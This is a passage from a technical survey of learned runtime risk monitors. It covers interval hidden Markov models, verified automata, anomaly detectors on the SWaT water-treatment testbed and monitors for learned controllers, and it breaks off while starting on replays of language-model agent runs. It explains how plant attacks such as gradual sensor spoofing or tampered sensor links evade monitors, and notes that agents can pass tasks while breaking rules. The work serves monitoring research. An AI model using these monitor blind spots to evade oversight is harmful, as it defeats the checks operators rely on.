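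A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of bad runs behind it. This monitor would have a precision of 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, but a much lower one in deployment. Better agents reduce precision further, because they commit fewer violations while the number of false alarms stays the same.

A low base rate also weakens the PAC guarantee for a directly learned monitor. If 0.8% of runs are bad, an automaton that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.8% of runs, so it satisfies a guarantee with ε = 1%. To guarantee that the monitor catches at least 90% of the bad runs, ε has to be a tenth of the base rate, or 0.08%. With δ = 5%, the first proposal then needs about 4,600 tests instead of 369.

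Long runs make low false-alarm rates hard to achieve. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in a 100-step run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers this figure, but a designer can't count on that. If 0.8% of runs contain a violation and the monitor detects 90% of them, the false-alarm rate per run must be at most 0.73% for half of the alarms to be correct. Over 100 independent steps, this allows one false alarm in roughly 14,000 steps.

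## Experiments where the true system is known

Learned monitors are easiest to evaluate on a system for which researchers have specified every state and probability. The researchers generate runs from this model, give a learning algorithm part of the information, and compare the learned monitor with the best one possible with the same sensor readings. On a real system, an observer can see whether a violation followed an alarm, but not how likely the violation was when the alarm went off.

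### The ideal monitor as a yardstick

The ideal monitor, as Skurka and colleagues call it, has the smallest mean squared error of all functions that assign a risk to each trace. This monitor keeps a probability for every hidden state, updates these probabilities after each reading, and reports the average risk. A monitor is cautious if its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's. A monitor that always reports a risk of 100% meets this definition, so the goal is to find the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one.

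The icy-road example of van der Maas and Junges is small enough that the ideal monitor can be worked out by hand. The car starts on a dry road, then moves onto ice with probability 9/10 or off the road with probability 1/10. From ice, it returns to a dry road with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4, or leaves the road for good with probability 1/4. The sensor still reports "icy" when the car is off the road.

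Three paths produce the readings dry, icy, icy. The car can stay on ice (probability 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40), slide from the ice off the road (also 9/40), or leave the road immediately (4/40). The last two end off the road, which gives the risk of 13/22. A dry reading proves that the car is on the road, so in longer runs the risk depends only on how many icy readings have arrived since the last dry one:

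| Icy readings in a row | Probability that the car is off the road |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 97% |

With a threshold of 25%, the ideal monitor raises an alarm at the second icy reading in a row. After three readings, the car is off the road in 32.5% of runs, and the monitor has raised an alarm in all of them. It has also raised one in the 22.5% of runs where the car is still on ice, which is a third of the safe runs. No monitor can catch the unsafe runs without these false alarms, because both kinds of run produce identical readings. In the 10% of runs where the car leaves the road at the first step, the alarm comes one reading late.

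More learning would therefore not improve a learned monitor with these error rates. Without the true model, its designers might blame the learning algorithm and collect more data, when only a better sensor would help.

### Early experiments with Prevent

Babaee, Gurfinkel and Fischmeister published an early monitor of this kind, *Prevent*, in 2018. Prevent learns either a Markov chain, using Alergia, or an HMM, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded events more likely. It combines the model with an automaton for the property and calculates the probability of a violation within a given number of steps from each combined state. It stores the results in a table, so the running monitor only estimates the current state and looks up the risk. Prevent needs only recorded events, whereas the method of Skurka and colleagues also needs a record of the true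 states.

The doctoral thesis *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019) compared Prevent's estimates with the true probabilities. In a small example that simulates a die by tossing coins, the learned Markov chain was typically off by 0.7 percentage points on one short trace, and the HMM by 10. The HMM's training algorithm had converged to a suboptimal solution, and the resulting model did not fully separate states with the same label.

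HMMs did better than chains in a larger test, reversing the earlier order. In this test, a ring of processes passes tokens around until only one is left, and the monitor had to predict whether the ring would reach that state in the next step. With nine processes there are 512 symbols, and learning a chain from the full traces took about 37 hours. With eleven processes, the learning program ran out of memory. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee therefore merged symbols with similar predictive value, which left alphabets of two to five symbols. On 100 test runs for each ring size, chains learned from the merged traces had typical errors of 53 to 94 percentage points, while HMMs of similar size had errors of 8 to 13.

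After merging, one symbol can stand for several situations with different futures. An HMM can distinguish these situations because several of its hidden states can emit the same symbol, whereas Alergia's chain allows only one next state for each symbol. The smaller alphabet made learning feasible, but the chains learned from it were useless as risk monitors.

In *Accelerated Learning of Predictive Runtime Monitors for Rare Failure*, Babaee, Ganesh and Sedwards (2019) learned monitors for violations that rarely appear in ordinary training data. They used importance sampling, which simulates a modified system where failures are common and weights each run by its probability in the original system divided by its probability in the modified one. For example, if a run requires two coin tosses to land heads, and heads has probability 0.5 in the original system and 0.9 in the modified one, the run's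 weight is (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.31.

The thesis reports a test on a file-transfer protocol that occasionally fails to confirm a transfer. Across 1,000 ordinary training sets of 10,000 runs each, the number of failures per set ranged from 6 to 34, so the estimated risk depended heavily on chance. A model learned from only 1,000 runs, half of them failures from the modified system, reproduced the true probability of failure over time almost exactly.

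To check the predictions from other states, Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee compared the distributions of predicted and true risks. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.19 with importance sampling and 0.63 with 10,000 ordinary runs, even though the ordinary set was hand-picked to contain a representative number of failures. Importance sampling requires a simulator with adjustable probabilities and a known weight for every run, so Skurka and colleagues rule it out for their own setting.

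They also criticise Prevent's option of keeping only the most likely hidden state to save time. On the icy road, the most likely state after one icy reading is ice. A monitor that keeps only this state would report that the car is certainly still on the road, although the true risk is 10%.

### Interval hidden Markov models

Skurka and colleagues replace each transition probability with a range, which gives an interval hidden Markov model (HMM). The monitor reports the highest risk that any ordinary HMM with probabilities within those ranges assigns to the trace. If the true model is one of these HMMs, the monitor never underestimates the risk. The calculation takes polynomial time.

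The learner knows the states and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It starts every range at nearly 0 to nearly 1 and gives this starting range the weight of a few observations. Suppose the weight is *n* and the car then leaves the dry road *N* times, *k* of them by going off the road. The range from *l* to *u* becomes

(*nl* + *k*)/(*n* + *N*) to (*nu* + *k*)/(*n* + *N*),

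and the weight rises to *n* + *N*. If new data fall outside the current ranges, the learner uses a smaller weight, so that contradictory data have more influence.

For example, suppose the range starts at 1% to 99% with a weight of 10. If 1 of the first 20 exits goes off the road, the range becomes 4% to 36%, while a simple count gives 5%, half the true value of 10%. After one icy reading, the interval monitor reports a risk of 36%, so at a threshold of 25% it raises an alarm that the ideal monitor would not. If 20 of the next 200 exits go off the road, the range narrows to 9% to 13%, and the interval monitor no longer raises this alarm.

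As the number of samples grows without limit, the ranges converge to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal one. With finite data, a range may exclude the true value. Its width shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, but the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√*N*. If the learner in the example processes 1,000 exits in one batch, the top of the range falls below the true 10% about 19% of the time, compared with about 48% for a simple count. The shortfall is usually small at that sample size, but the monitor is no longer guaranteed to be cautious.

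Rare states get few samples, so their ranges remain wide and the monitor overestimates their risk. Skurka and colleagues address this with conformance testing. They sample test traces and calculate the lowest and highest risk the model allows for each. Until the average gap between the two falls below a chosen limit, they take the traces with large gaps, pick hidden states the car or aircraft could plausibly have been in during those traces, and start new simulations from those states. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so a log of past runs is not enough.

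### How the interval monitors performed

The benchmarks come largely from *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021), which also introduced the monitoring algorithm that Skurka and colleagues adapted. In the airport benchmarks, the monitor predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a ground vehicle. In the robot benchmarks, it predicts whether two robots will collide, and in the snakes-and-ladders benchmarks, whether the player will reach the final square.

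| Benchmark | States | Readings before the estimate | Steps predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 15 | 5 |
| Robots, small | 1,001 | 10 | 20 |
| Robots, large | 2,161 | 12 | 20 |
| Airport, small | 1,170 | 15 | 25 |
| Airport, large | 10,760 | 125 | 35 |
| Airport, large, noisier sensors | 21,520 | 125 | 35 |

Skurka and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and usually tested the monitors on 500 traces, or 200 for the two largest benchmarks. They compared the interval monitor with an HMM built from simple counts and with two methods that learn to predict risk directly from readings: a regression and a neural network with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to calibrate a model's outputs.

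In the small robot benchmark, the HMM built from counts understated the risk on almost half the traces, roughly as expected from an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The interval monitor almost never understated the risk. It missed fewer dangerous traces than the ideal monitor at every threshold because it is more cautious and raises more alarms, but the increase in false alarms was modest. In the small airport benchmark, the interval monitor's error rates almost matched those of the ideal monitor.

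Most of the HMM's underestimates were small. To find out whether they could be large, Skurka and colleagues built a system with 15 sections, each harder to reach than the one before, and tested the monitors on 100 traces that carried some risk. Because there were few samples from the remote sections, the HMM rated some very risky traces as nearly safe. The interval monitor had wide ranges there and overstated the risk instead. This result is the best argument for intervals if an operator cares most about rare situations.

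The regression and the neural network did much worse, but the test conditions favoured the model-based monitors. Their learner was given the possible states and transitions, as well as the true state at each step of training, while the other two methods used only observable data. The conformal method was also designed for systems without randomness in their dynamics. The results are stronger evidence that a good simulator is valuable than that Markov models generally beat neural networks.

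Refinement helped unevenly. In one version of the large robot benchmark, it produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference in the small airport benchmark. The times below are for the large robot benchmark:

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMM from counts | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval HMM without refinement | 220 s | 20 ms |
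| Interval HMM with refinement | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

The interval monitor takes 20 milliseconds for 12 readings, which is fast enough for many physical systems, and Skurka and colleagues had not tried to optimise it.

Results were less encouraging for the "coarse" variants, in which the learner did not receive some of the variables that make up the true state. The convergence theorem does not apply to these variants. The interval monitor remained cautious in most of them, but on the coarse snakes-and-ladders board it substantially understated some risks, and at some thresholds it missed more dangerous traces than the ideal monitor. It still understated fewer risks than the HMM did.

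Intervals cannot fix the averaging that coarse states cause. Suppose the learner's only states for the icy road are the two sensor readings. In runs of three readings, the car is off the road during 27% of icy readings, so the learner assigns each a risk of 27%, whether the true risk is 10% or 59%. More data would narrow the interval around 27% and make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

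On the largest benchmarks, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal, though the interval monitor erred on the safe side. The run on the version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours, so the results cover only its coarse variant and the version with 10,760 states. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were much rarer in these systems. Since violations are rare in most systems worth monitoring, this failure matters more than the good results on the small boards and robots.

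### Automata verified against a known model

Van der Maas and Junges assume that the HMM is known, so it does not have to be learned, and ask whether a finite automaton can replace the risk calculation without error. A trace is unsafe if its risk is above an upper threshold and safe if its risk is below a lower one. A monitor is correct up to a given length if it accepts every unsafe trace up to that length and no safe ones, which means it has no missed or false alarms. If the thresholds differ, the monitor may accept or reject traces whose risk falls between them.

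The table of risks for the icy road shows that the two-reading rule is correct for runs of any length and any single threshold between 10% and 59%, so the exact threshold within that range does not affect the monitor.

Larger systems have too many traces to check one by one, so the verification procedure looks for a single mistake. To find a missed alarm, it runs the HMM and the automaton side by side and lets an imaginary player choose the next reading at each step. The player cannot see the HMM's hidden state, so the choice cannot depend on it. If the HMM produces a different reading from the one chosen, the run restarts.

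Suppose the player chooses dry, icy, icy. On each attempt, the car ends off the road with probability 32.5% and on ice with probability 22.5%. Otherwise, a dry reading restarts the run. The probability of eventually ending off the road is therefore 32.5/55, which is again 13/22. The restarts turn a conditional probability into an ordinary one, so an existing tool can search for a sequence of choices that leads to high risk without an alarm. If it finds one, L* uses it as a counterexample to build a new automaton. If the tool proves that no such sequence exists, and a similar search finds no false alarms, the monitor is correct.

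Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor is coNP-complete. A single misclassified trace is enough to show quickly that a monitor is wrong, but no known method can always show quickly that a monitor is right. The proof translates logical formulas into HMMs. Each trace represents an assignment of true or false to the variables, and its risk is the share of the formula's clauses that it satisfies, so finding a trace with a risk of 1 amounts to satisfying the formula. Even approximating the highest possible risk is hard in general.

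The search tool often avoids the worst case. These are some of the monitors that it proved correct, with a threshold of 30%:

| System | States in the HMM | States in the monitor | Longest trace | Traces covered | Check for missed alarms | Check for false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuelling | 132 | 31 | 10 | 10²² | 6 s | 6 s |
| Robots | 385 | 288 | 9 | 10¹⁴ | 80 s | 79 s |
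| Airport | 128 | 394 | 10 | 10¹³ | 21 min | 8 min |
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 489 | 16 | 10¹¹ | 24 min | 81 min |

The number of traces is a poor guide to how hard a system is to check, since the system with the most traces was the quickest. The length of the runs matters more. For example, with a three-state version of the icy road, one check took less than a second for runs of up to 10 readings and 21 minutes for runs of up to 25. Many agents take hundreds of steps, and a proof for the first 25 gives no guarantee about the rest.

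To compare testing with proof, van der Maas and Junges ran the same learning algorithm but checked each proposed automaton on up to 100,000 random traces. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the final monitor still missed alarms, although none had false alarms. The verified learner was not consistently slower, partly because it needed at most half as many rounds of checking. Its monitors were up to five times smaller. Allowing them to give either answer for traces with a risk between 10% and 35% made them another two to five times smaller.

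These proofs apply only to the given HMM. If the car leaves the dry road 30% of the time instead of 10%, a single icy reading means a risk of 30%, and the automaton proved correct for the icy road misses it. One could try to verify an automaton against an interval model, so that the proof covers every HMM within the ranges. Neither paper attempts this.

### When there is no true model to compare with

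Even in the coarse variants, a finite Markov model generated every run, so the researchers could grade the monitors against it. In the thesis, Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee also tried Prevent on a system without such a model, the flight software of a six-rotor drone. An added process used up processor time and caused errors in the messages between other processes. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee trained an HMM with 19 hidden states on one second of disrupted operation, then tested it on a recording in which the disruption began partway through the flight.

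The estimated chance of a message error within 50 events peaked at 15%, about 45 events before an error occurred. At some other points the estimate fell to zero because the training data did not contain the observed sequence of events, so the monitor could not match it to any hidden state.

Nobody can tell from one error in one recording whether 15% was a good estimate, since an ideal monitor might have reported 90% or 2% at that moment. For systems like this, the thesis proposes comparing the average predicted time until an event with the average observed time. These averages can agree even if the monitor overstates the risk in safe moments and understates it in dangerous ones.

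According to the thesis, a system whose behaviour changes a lot may not fit a Markov model, and adding states to improve the fit can make the model too large to manage. If no finite model is correct, the convergence theorems do not apply, and a narrow interval is no longer evidence of an accurate estimate. The coarse snakes-and-ladders board is probably the closest these experiments come to this situation, and the interval monitor was no longer cautious there.

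## Case studies on industrial plants and learned controllers

Researchers have no true model of real equipment to check an extracted automaton against, so they record the equipment in normal operation, attack it on a schedule, and count the attacks that set off an alarm. Much of this evidence comes from one small water-treatment plant in Singapore.

### The SWaT plant and its attacks

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working version of a city water treatment plant that filters five gallons a minute. The water passes through six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. In each stage, programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. For example, the first stage's controller opens an inlet valve when the water in its tank falls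 to a low mark and closes it when the water reaches a high mark.

Each such rule is simple, but the whole plant is hard to model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System* that experts from Singapore's public utility spent months trying to model SWaT by hand and failed. SWaT is therefore a natural candidate for learned models.

*Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020) describes the plant's main dataset, which contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days around the end of 2015. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks over the next four. Each second is labelled as normal or under attack.

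*DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) describes attacks that lasted between two minutes and nine hours. In one, the attacker opened a valve for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow. In another, the attacker lowered a level sensor's reading by half a millimetre per second for seven minutes so that the controller would overfill the tank.

A monitor trained only on the seven days of normal operation can detect deviations but can't distinguish an attack from a broken valve, although an operator would want to know about both.

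### Timed automata for the plant

The best-known automaton-based monitor for SWaT is *TABOR*, which Lin, Adepu and colleagues published in 2018. It groups the signals by controller, then converts each sensor's readings into a few symbols. For the raw-water tank, the symbols show whether the level is rising slowly, rising quickly, constant or falling quickly.

The software learns a timed automaton from the symbols, in which the next state can depend on how long something took as well as on what happened. In the tank's automaton, a slow rise leads from the start state to one of three states, depending on whether the rise took up to 600 time steps, 601 to 2,460, or longer. One loop describes the tank's usual cycle, in which the level rises slowly, then quickly, stays constant, falls quickly, and starts to rise again.

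A second model, a Bayesian network, links the sensors to the pumps and valves through conditional probabilities. For example, a quick fall in the tank's level has probability zero if the inlet valve is closed and the outlet pump is off. The monitor raises an alarm if the automaton has no valid transition or if the network gives the current combination probability zero. The operator can then see which sensor or pump caused the alarm.

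In a comparison by Abdelaty and colleagues, TABOR detected 24 of the 36 attacks, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 79%. Both percentages are calculated over seconds, so for each hour of attack, TABOR produced about 47 minutes of correct alarms and 8 minutes of false alarms.

TABOR's design makes it likely to miss some attacks. If an attacker fakes a falling water level while the inlet is open and the pump is off, the Bayesian network detects the fake, but if the pump is draining the tank, only the timing can reveal it. TABOR also models each controller's signals separately, so it may miss an attack that keeps each set of signals plausible and violates only a relation between two stages.

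False alarms are also likely, because the process is slow and a week of recordings contains only 89 transitions from the tank automaton's start state. A normal pattern that occurs in one in every 100 such transitions has a 41% chance of not appearing in the recordings.

Brouwer (2020), in *Learning Timed Mealy Machines of the Physical Processes*, dropped the Bayesian network and learned one timed Mealy machine per subprocess. A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to transitions instead of states. The method needs no expert knowledge of the plant. It detected 28 of the 36 attacks, and about 85% of its alarms were relevant.

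That is four more than TABOR detected, a small difference in a set of only 36 attacks. Even if these were a random sample of all possible attacks, 28 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 62% to 88%.

### Automata for control-network traffic

A monitor can also watch the messages between a plant's computers. An operator's workstation typically sends each controller the same queries repeatedly, in the same order. In 2013, Goldenberg and Wool used this regularity to build an automaton with one state for each message in the cycle. It raises an alarm if a message is new, out of order or repeated.

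A single automaton usually becomes very large and raises many false alarms when the workstation runs several cycles at once, each with its own timing (Kleinmann and Wool, 2017, *Automatic Construction of Statechart-Based Anomaly Detection Models for Multi-Threaded Industrial Control Systems*). If one cycle has 10 queries and another has 12, an automaton that tracks the position in both needs up to 120 states. The queries from one round of each cycle can arrive in 646,646 orders, and the training data will contain only a few of them.

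The solution is a statechart with a separate automaton for each cycle (10 and 12 states in this example) and a selector that passes each message to the right automaton. The algorithm first builds a Markov chain of the whole stream, then groups messages by how frequent they are and how many different messages precede or follow them. The grouping was 99.6% accurate on artificial streams.

The statecharts' median false-alarm rate was as low as 0.483%. If that rate is per message, a channel carrying one message a second would still produce about 17 false alarms an hour.

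Traffic patterns can also change during the day. Markman, Wool and Cardenas (2018), in *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks*, studied one day of traffic from a large water-treatment plant in the United States, with 935 channels between workstations and controllers. An earlier analysis had found clear cycles in only 28% of the channels, so Markman and Wool had switched to an automaton that records which query may follow which within a burst of messages, much like last-event merging. When trained on the first half of the day, the automaton became less accurate as the second half went on.

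The cause was often a sudden switch between patterns. Markman and colleagues divided the day into 100 slices and compared the transitions in each. On many channels, the traffic kept to one pattern for hours and then changed abruptly. For example, one controller started to receive a query for a new memory range after about six hours. About 44% of the channels switched at most ten times, while 38% switched more than 25 times and had no clear phases.

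The team tried two remedies, a separate automaton for each phase and training on bursts sampled from the whole day. The table gives the share of queries that each model accepted as normal after training on a third of the data:

| Model | One stretch of the day | Samples from the whole day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One automaton per channel | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| One automaton per phase | 88.2% | 98.9% |

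Sampling accounts for nearly all the improvement in false alarms, while separate automata make the model stricter. Markman and colleagues measure a model's permissiveness by dividing the number of bursts of length *b* that it allows by the number of possible bursts, *s*ᵇ for *s* symbols, and taking the *b*-th root. If a model allows 16 of the 10,000 possible four-query bursts over ten symbols, its permissiveness is 0.2, as if two of the ten symbols were allowed at each step. The separate automata lowered permissiveness by 14% on average.

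The 99% figure is probably optimistic for a monitor in service. The test bursts came from the same day as the training bursts and lay between them, so the test does not measure how well the model would work the next day. The network carried 795 packets a second, and even if only a tenth of them were queries, a 1.1% error rate would mean nearly one rejected query per second. The team left tests with real attacks to future work.

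### Monitors without automata on the same plant

*DAICS* achieved the best results yet on SWaT two years after TABOR. Its neural network predicts sensor readings, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction error stays above a threshold for 30 seconds. The monitor also keeps a list of the 146 combinations of pump and valve states that occurred during a week of normal operation, and raises an alarm on any other combination. If a technician marks an alarm as false, the software adds the combination to the list or retrains part of the network.

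DAICS detected 33 of the 36 attacks, one of them only after it had ended, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 86%. It also raised 645 false alarms in four days, or 6.6 an hour, and a technician had to handle each one. Without the technician's corrections, it raised 1,251. However, if a technician dismisses a real attack, that correction trains the monitor to accept it.

Waiting before reporting an alarm reduces the workload. The last column below counts one correct alarm for each detected attack:

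| Waiting time | False alarms per hour | Attacks detected | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.6 | 33 | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 1.96 | 33 | 15% |
| 20 seconds | 0.95 | 28 | 23% |

Waiting five seconds before raising an alarm removed 70% of the false alarms without reducing the number of attacks detected. Operators of automaton-based monitors could try the same delay.

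The strongest competitor on false alarms is a set of rules that engineers wrote by hand. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, describe a monitor that checks conditions derived from the plant's design. For example, if a valve is open, the flow meter behind it must show flow, and a tank's level must match the water that has entered and left it. They observed no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 event, but they don't count an alarm as false if it was caused by a valve sticking and opening late.

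In Adepu and Mathur's own tests, the monitor detected 33 of 37 attacks (89%). They then let independent teams attack the plant at two competitions. The monitor detected 10 of 18 attacks in 2016 and 21 of 31 in 2017 (63% overall). A second version, which ran the same rules on the plant's central data store, detected 24 of the 31 attacks in 2017.

Some of the missed attacks did not affect the water, such as one that blanked the operator's screen. Others exploited gaps in the rules, which at first did not cover the water's chemistry. Both versions missed all four attacks in which the teams tampered with the connections between sensors and controllers. The controllers kept using the last values they had received, so the monitors' input still looked normal.

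The drop from 89% to 63% is the best available indication of how much scripted attacks inflate a monitor's measured performance. The results for TABOR, Brouwer's machines and DAICS all come from the original 36 attacks.

Recent work focuses more on limiting false alarms. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct the plant's signals and used conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold. They measured how much the reconstruction error rises from one ten-second window to the next during normal operation, and chose the threshold that only 0.1% of these rises exceed. If future normal operation resembles the calibration data, about one window in 1,000 will set off a false alarm, which is about one false alarm every 2.8 hours.

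At this setting, the monitor detected 20 of the 41 attacks that Koistinen and colleagues count. Its detection rate is lower than TABOR's, but TABOR has no comparable control over false alarms. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm every six months can be too many in industry. Meeting that standard would require a false-alarm rate roughly a thousand times lower, and six days of normal data are not enough to calibrate it.

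| Monitor | Attacks detected | Evidence on false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TABOR | 24 of 36 | 86% of alarm seconds correct |
| Brouwer's Mealy machines | 28 of 36 | about 85% of alarms relevant |
| DAICS | 33 of 36 | 92% of alarm seconds correct; 6.6 false alarms an hour |
| Handwritten rules | 31 of 49, by independent teams | none observed in normal operation |
| Neural network with conformal threshold | 20 of 41 | 0.1% of normal ten-second windows |

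### What the scores measure

DAICS has a precision of 92% when measured by seconds but only about 5% when measured by alarms, because long attacks contribute many correctly flagged seconds while many false alarms are short. Technicians respond to alarms, so the 5% figure better reflects what using it would be like.

Many SWaT studies report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually calculated from individual time points. Koistinen and colleagues point out that a single attack accounts for over 40% of the attack points. A simple neural network that detected only 5 of the 41 attacks scored 0.72. Their own monitor scored 0.03 when it detected 20 attacks, because it raises an alarm when the error jumps but flags few of the remaining time points in the attack.

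Counting detected attacks has the opposite weakness, because a monitor can detect attacks by luck. Koistinen and colleagues tested a baseline that flagged 86% of normal windows and was credited with detecting 33 of the 41 attacks. If DAICS's 6.6 false alarms an hour were spread at random, the chance of at least one falling within a 15-minute attack would be 81%. At 1.96 false alarms an hour, the chance would be 39%. DAICS still detected 33 attacks at that lower rate, so luck is unlikely to explain most of its detections.

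The conformal monitor detected 20 attacks, and for 15 of them its alarm pointed to the right equipment. A version that used only summaries of network traffic detected nine attacks, but its alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers.

A score that rewards early detection can be misleading too. Lin and colleagues describe a competition to detect seven attacks on a simulated water network. Half of the score is for speed, and half is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal time without an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm all the time would therefore score 0.75. The best of 51 student groups combined a Markov model with a statistical method and scored 0.924.

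Labels can also differ between studies. In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) report an F1 score of about 0.983 on SWaT data, well above TABOR's 0.823, but they labelled the data with simple process rules instead of the recorded attacks. Their small neural network learned to reproduce rules that a monitor could apply directly.

Reuse of the SWaT dataset makes all these results less reliable. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) calls it probably the most used dataset for intrusion detection in its field, and notes that papers hardly ever state which version they used. SWaT is still in use, for example in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which compares eleven detectors with contaminated training data.

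Abdelaty and colleagues chose their settings to maximise the F1 score. Only the four test days contain attacks, so they tuned and evaluated their method on the same attacks. After years of such tuning, a method that detects a few more of the 36 attacks may simply fit these particular attacks better.

Attacks are also unrealistically frequent in the test data, at nine a day, whereas a real plant may run for years without one. At the real plant's rate, nearly all alarms from any of the learned monitors would be false.

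SWaT has real pumps, sensor noise and ageing equipment, which simulations tend to leave out. These have exposed a problem that would affect both automata and neural networks.

### When normal behaviour changes

The problem appears even within the normal week. Wang and colleagues learned Markov chains from four of the seven normal days and kept the other three for testing. They wanted to verify 47 properties, each limiting how often a sensor may leave its operating range. The limit was 20% above the share of time the sensor had spent outside that range in the training data.

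Their method refines its abstraction much as TriCEGAR is designed to. It starts with a single predicate, such as whether a tank's level is above 1,100 mm, and adds another if the learned chain violates the limit but the test data do not. The chains use as many past observations as prediction requires. The team verified 24 properties this way, usually with fewer than 100 states, and found 4 violated. For the other 19 there was nothing to learn, because the sensor never went past that end of its range during training.

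At least two of the 24 verified properties did not hold in the test data. In one chain, the water's conductivity was above its range 65% of the time, within the limit of 73%, but in the three test days it was above the range all the time. The method missed this because it checks the test data only if the chain exceeds the limit. Wang and colleagues suggest using the chains as runtime monitors but did not test this. A risk monitor built from the conductivity chain would have relied on an outdated estimate within days.

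The same conductivity sensor caused trouble in later studies. Abdelaty and colleagues found that it read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre during the normal week and between 168 and 267 during the test days. Koistinen and colleagues ran their 2015 model on data from 2017, when there were no attacks, and this sensor repeatedly set off alarms. The overall false-alarm rate rose about tenfold, to three or four alarms an hour.

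A new threshold from the 2017 data brought false alarms in the 2019 recordings back to an acceptable level. But the model then failed to detect the 2019 attacks reliably, perhaps because the plant's configuration had changed. An operator monitoring only the false-alarm rate would have thought the new threshold had solved the problem.

### Monitors for learned controllers

In SWaT, the controllers run code that engineers wrote and the danger comes from outside, but a neural network controller can itself make dangerous decisions. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built SMARLA, a risk monitor for agents trained by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each available action, called its Q-value.

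SMARLA abstracts the Q-values instead of the agent's surroundings. It divides each value by a chosen width *d* and rounds up, and two situations share an abstract state if the results match for every action. Suppose a driving agent's Q-values are 7.2 for braking and 9.1 for continuing in one situation, and 6.4 and 5.9 in another. With *d* = 5, all four values round up to 2, so the situations are merged even though the agent would continue in the first and brake in the second. With *d* = 2, the results are (4, 5) and (4, 3), so the situations stay separate.

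The software runs the agent many times, labels each run safe or unsafe, and trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict the label from these abstract states. It does not connect the states into an automaton. During a new run, the forest estimates the probability of a violation at every step, with a confidence interval.

The operator can choose which end of the interval to compare with the alarm threshold. Suppose the estimate is 45%, the interval runs from 35% to 55%, and the threshold is 50%. A monitor that uses the upper end raises an alarm now, while one that uses the lower end waits for stronger evidence.

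On three standard reinforcement-learning problems, SMARLA predicted violations accurately about halfway through a run, with a false-positive rate that Zolfagharian and colleagues describe as low. That is much earlier than the SWaT monitors, which react to attacks already under way. But the problems were simulated, so the team could generate as many labelled violations as it needed. Half a run may also leave too little time to intervene in some systems, since half of a ten-second manoeuvre is only five seconds.

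Q-values reflect what the agent expects, so if training has left it overconfident about a dangerous situation, the monitor may merge that situation with safe ones. The method also assumes that the agent has a fixed list of actions and always chooses the same one in the same situation, which rules out most language-model agents.

*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to using an extracted automaton. It builds a Markov decision process as an abstract model of the whole system, meaning the neural controller and the machine it controls. The model estimates safety while the system runs. Before deployment, it also guides falsification, which is a search for conditions that make the system fail.

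Xie and colleagues report effective monitoring on several industry-level systems, and a search that outperformed the best existing falsification methods. The search results are only indirect evidence about the monitor, because in falsification the tester runs every suspected failure on the system itself, so a wrong prediction wastes one test. A monitor's predictions don't get this second check, so a wrong one becomes a false alarm or a missed violation.

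## Replays of recorded language-model agent runs

Benchmark developers publish thousands of recorded runs of language-model agents, usually with a label for how each run ended. Researchers can test a monitor on these recordings without a plant or a simulator by feeding it each run's events in order and comparing its alarms with the labels. But most labels record only whether the agent completed its task. Some failures are harmless, and an agent can complete its task by breaking a rule. For example, if the coding agent deploys an untested program that happens to work, its run will probably count as a success.

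### Twelve collections of runs

Cho and colleagues replayed runs from twelve public collections, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and teams of agents. For each collection, they extracted an automaton from 80% of the runs by last-event merging and tested it on the other 20%. The automata had between 7 and 43 states, and their average replay fitness on the test runs was at least 0.997. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, 240 runs were enough to reach a fitness of 0.99.

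Nine of the collections have usable outcome labels. The AUROC in the table measures how well a classifier built on the automaton separates failing from successful runs after they end (unsafe from safe runs in ATBench).

| Collection | Type of task | Runs | States | AUROC |
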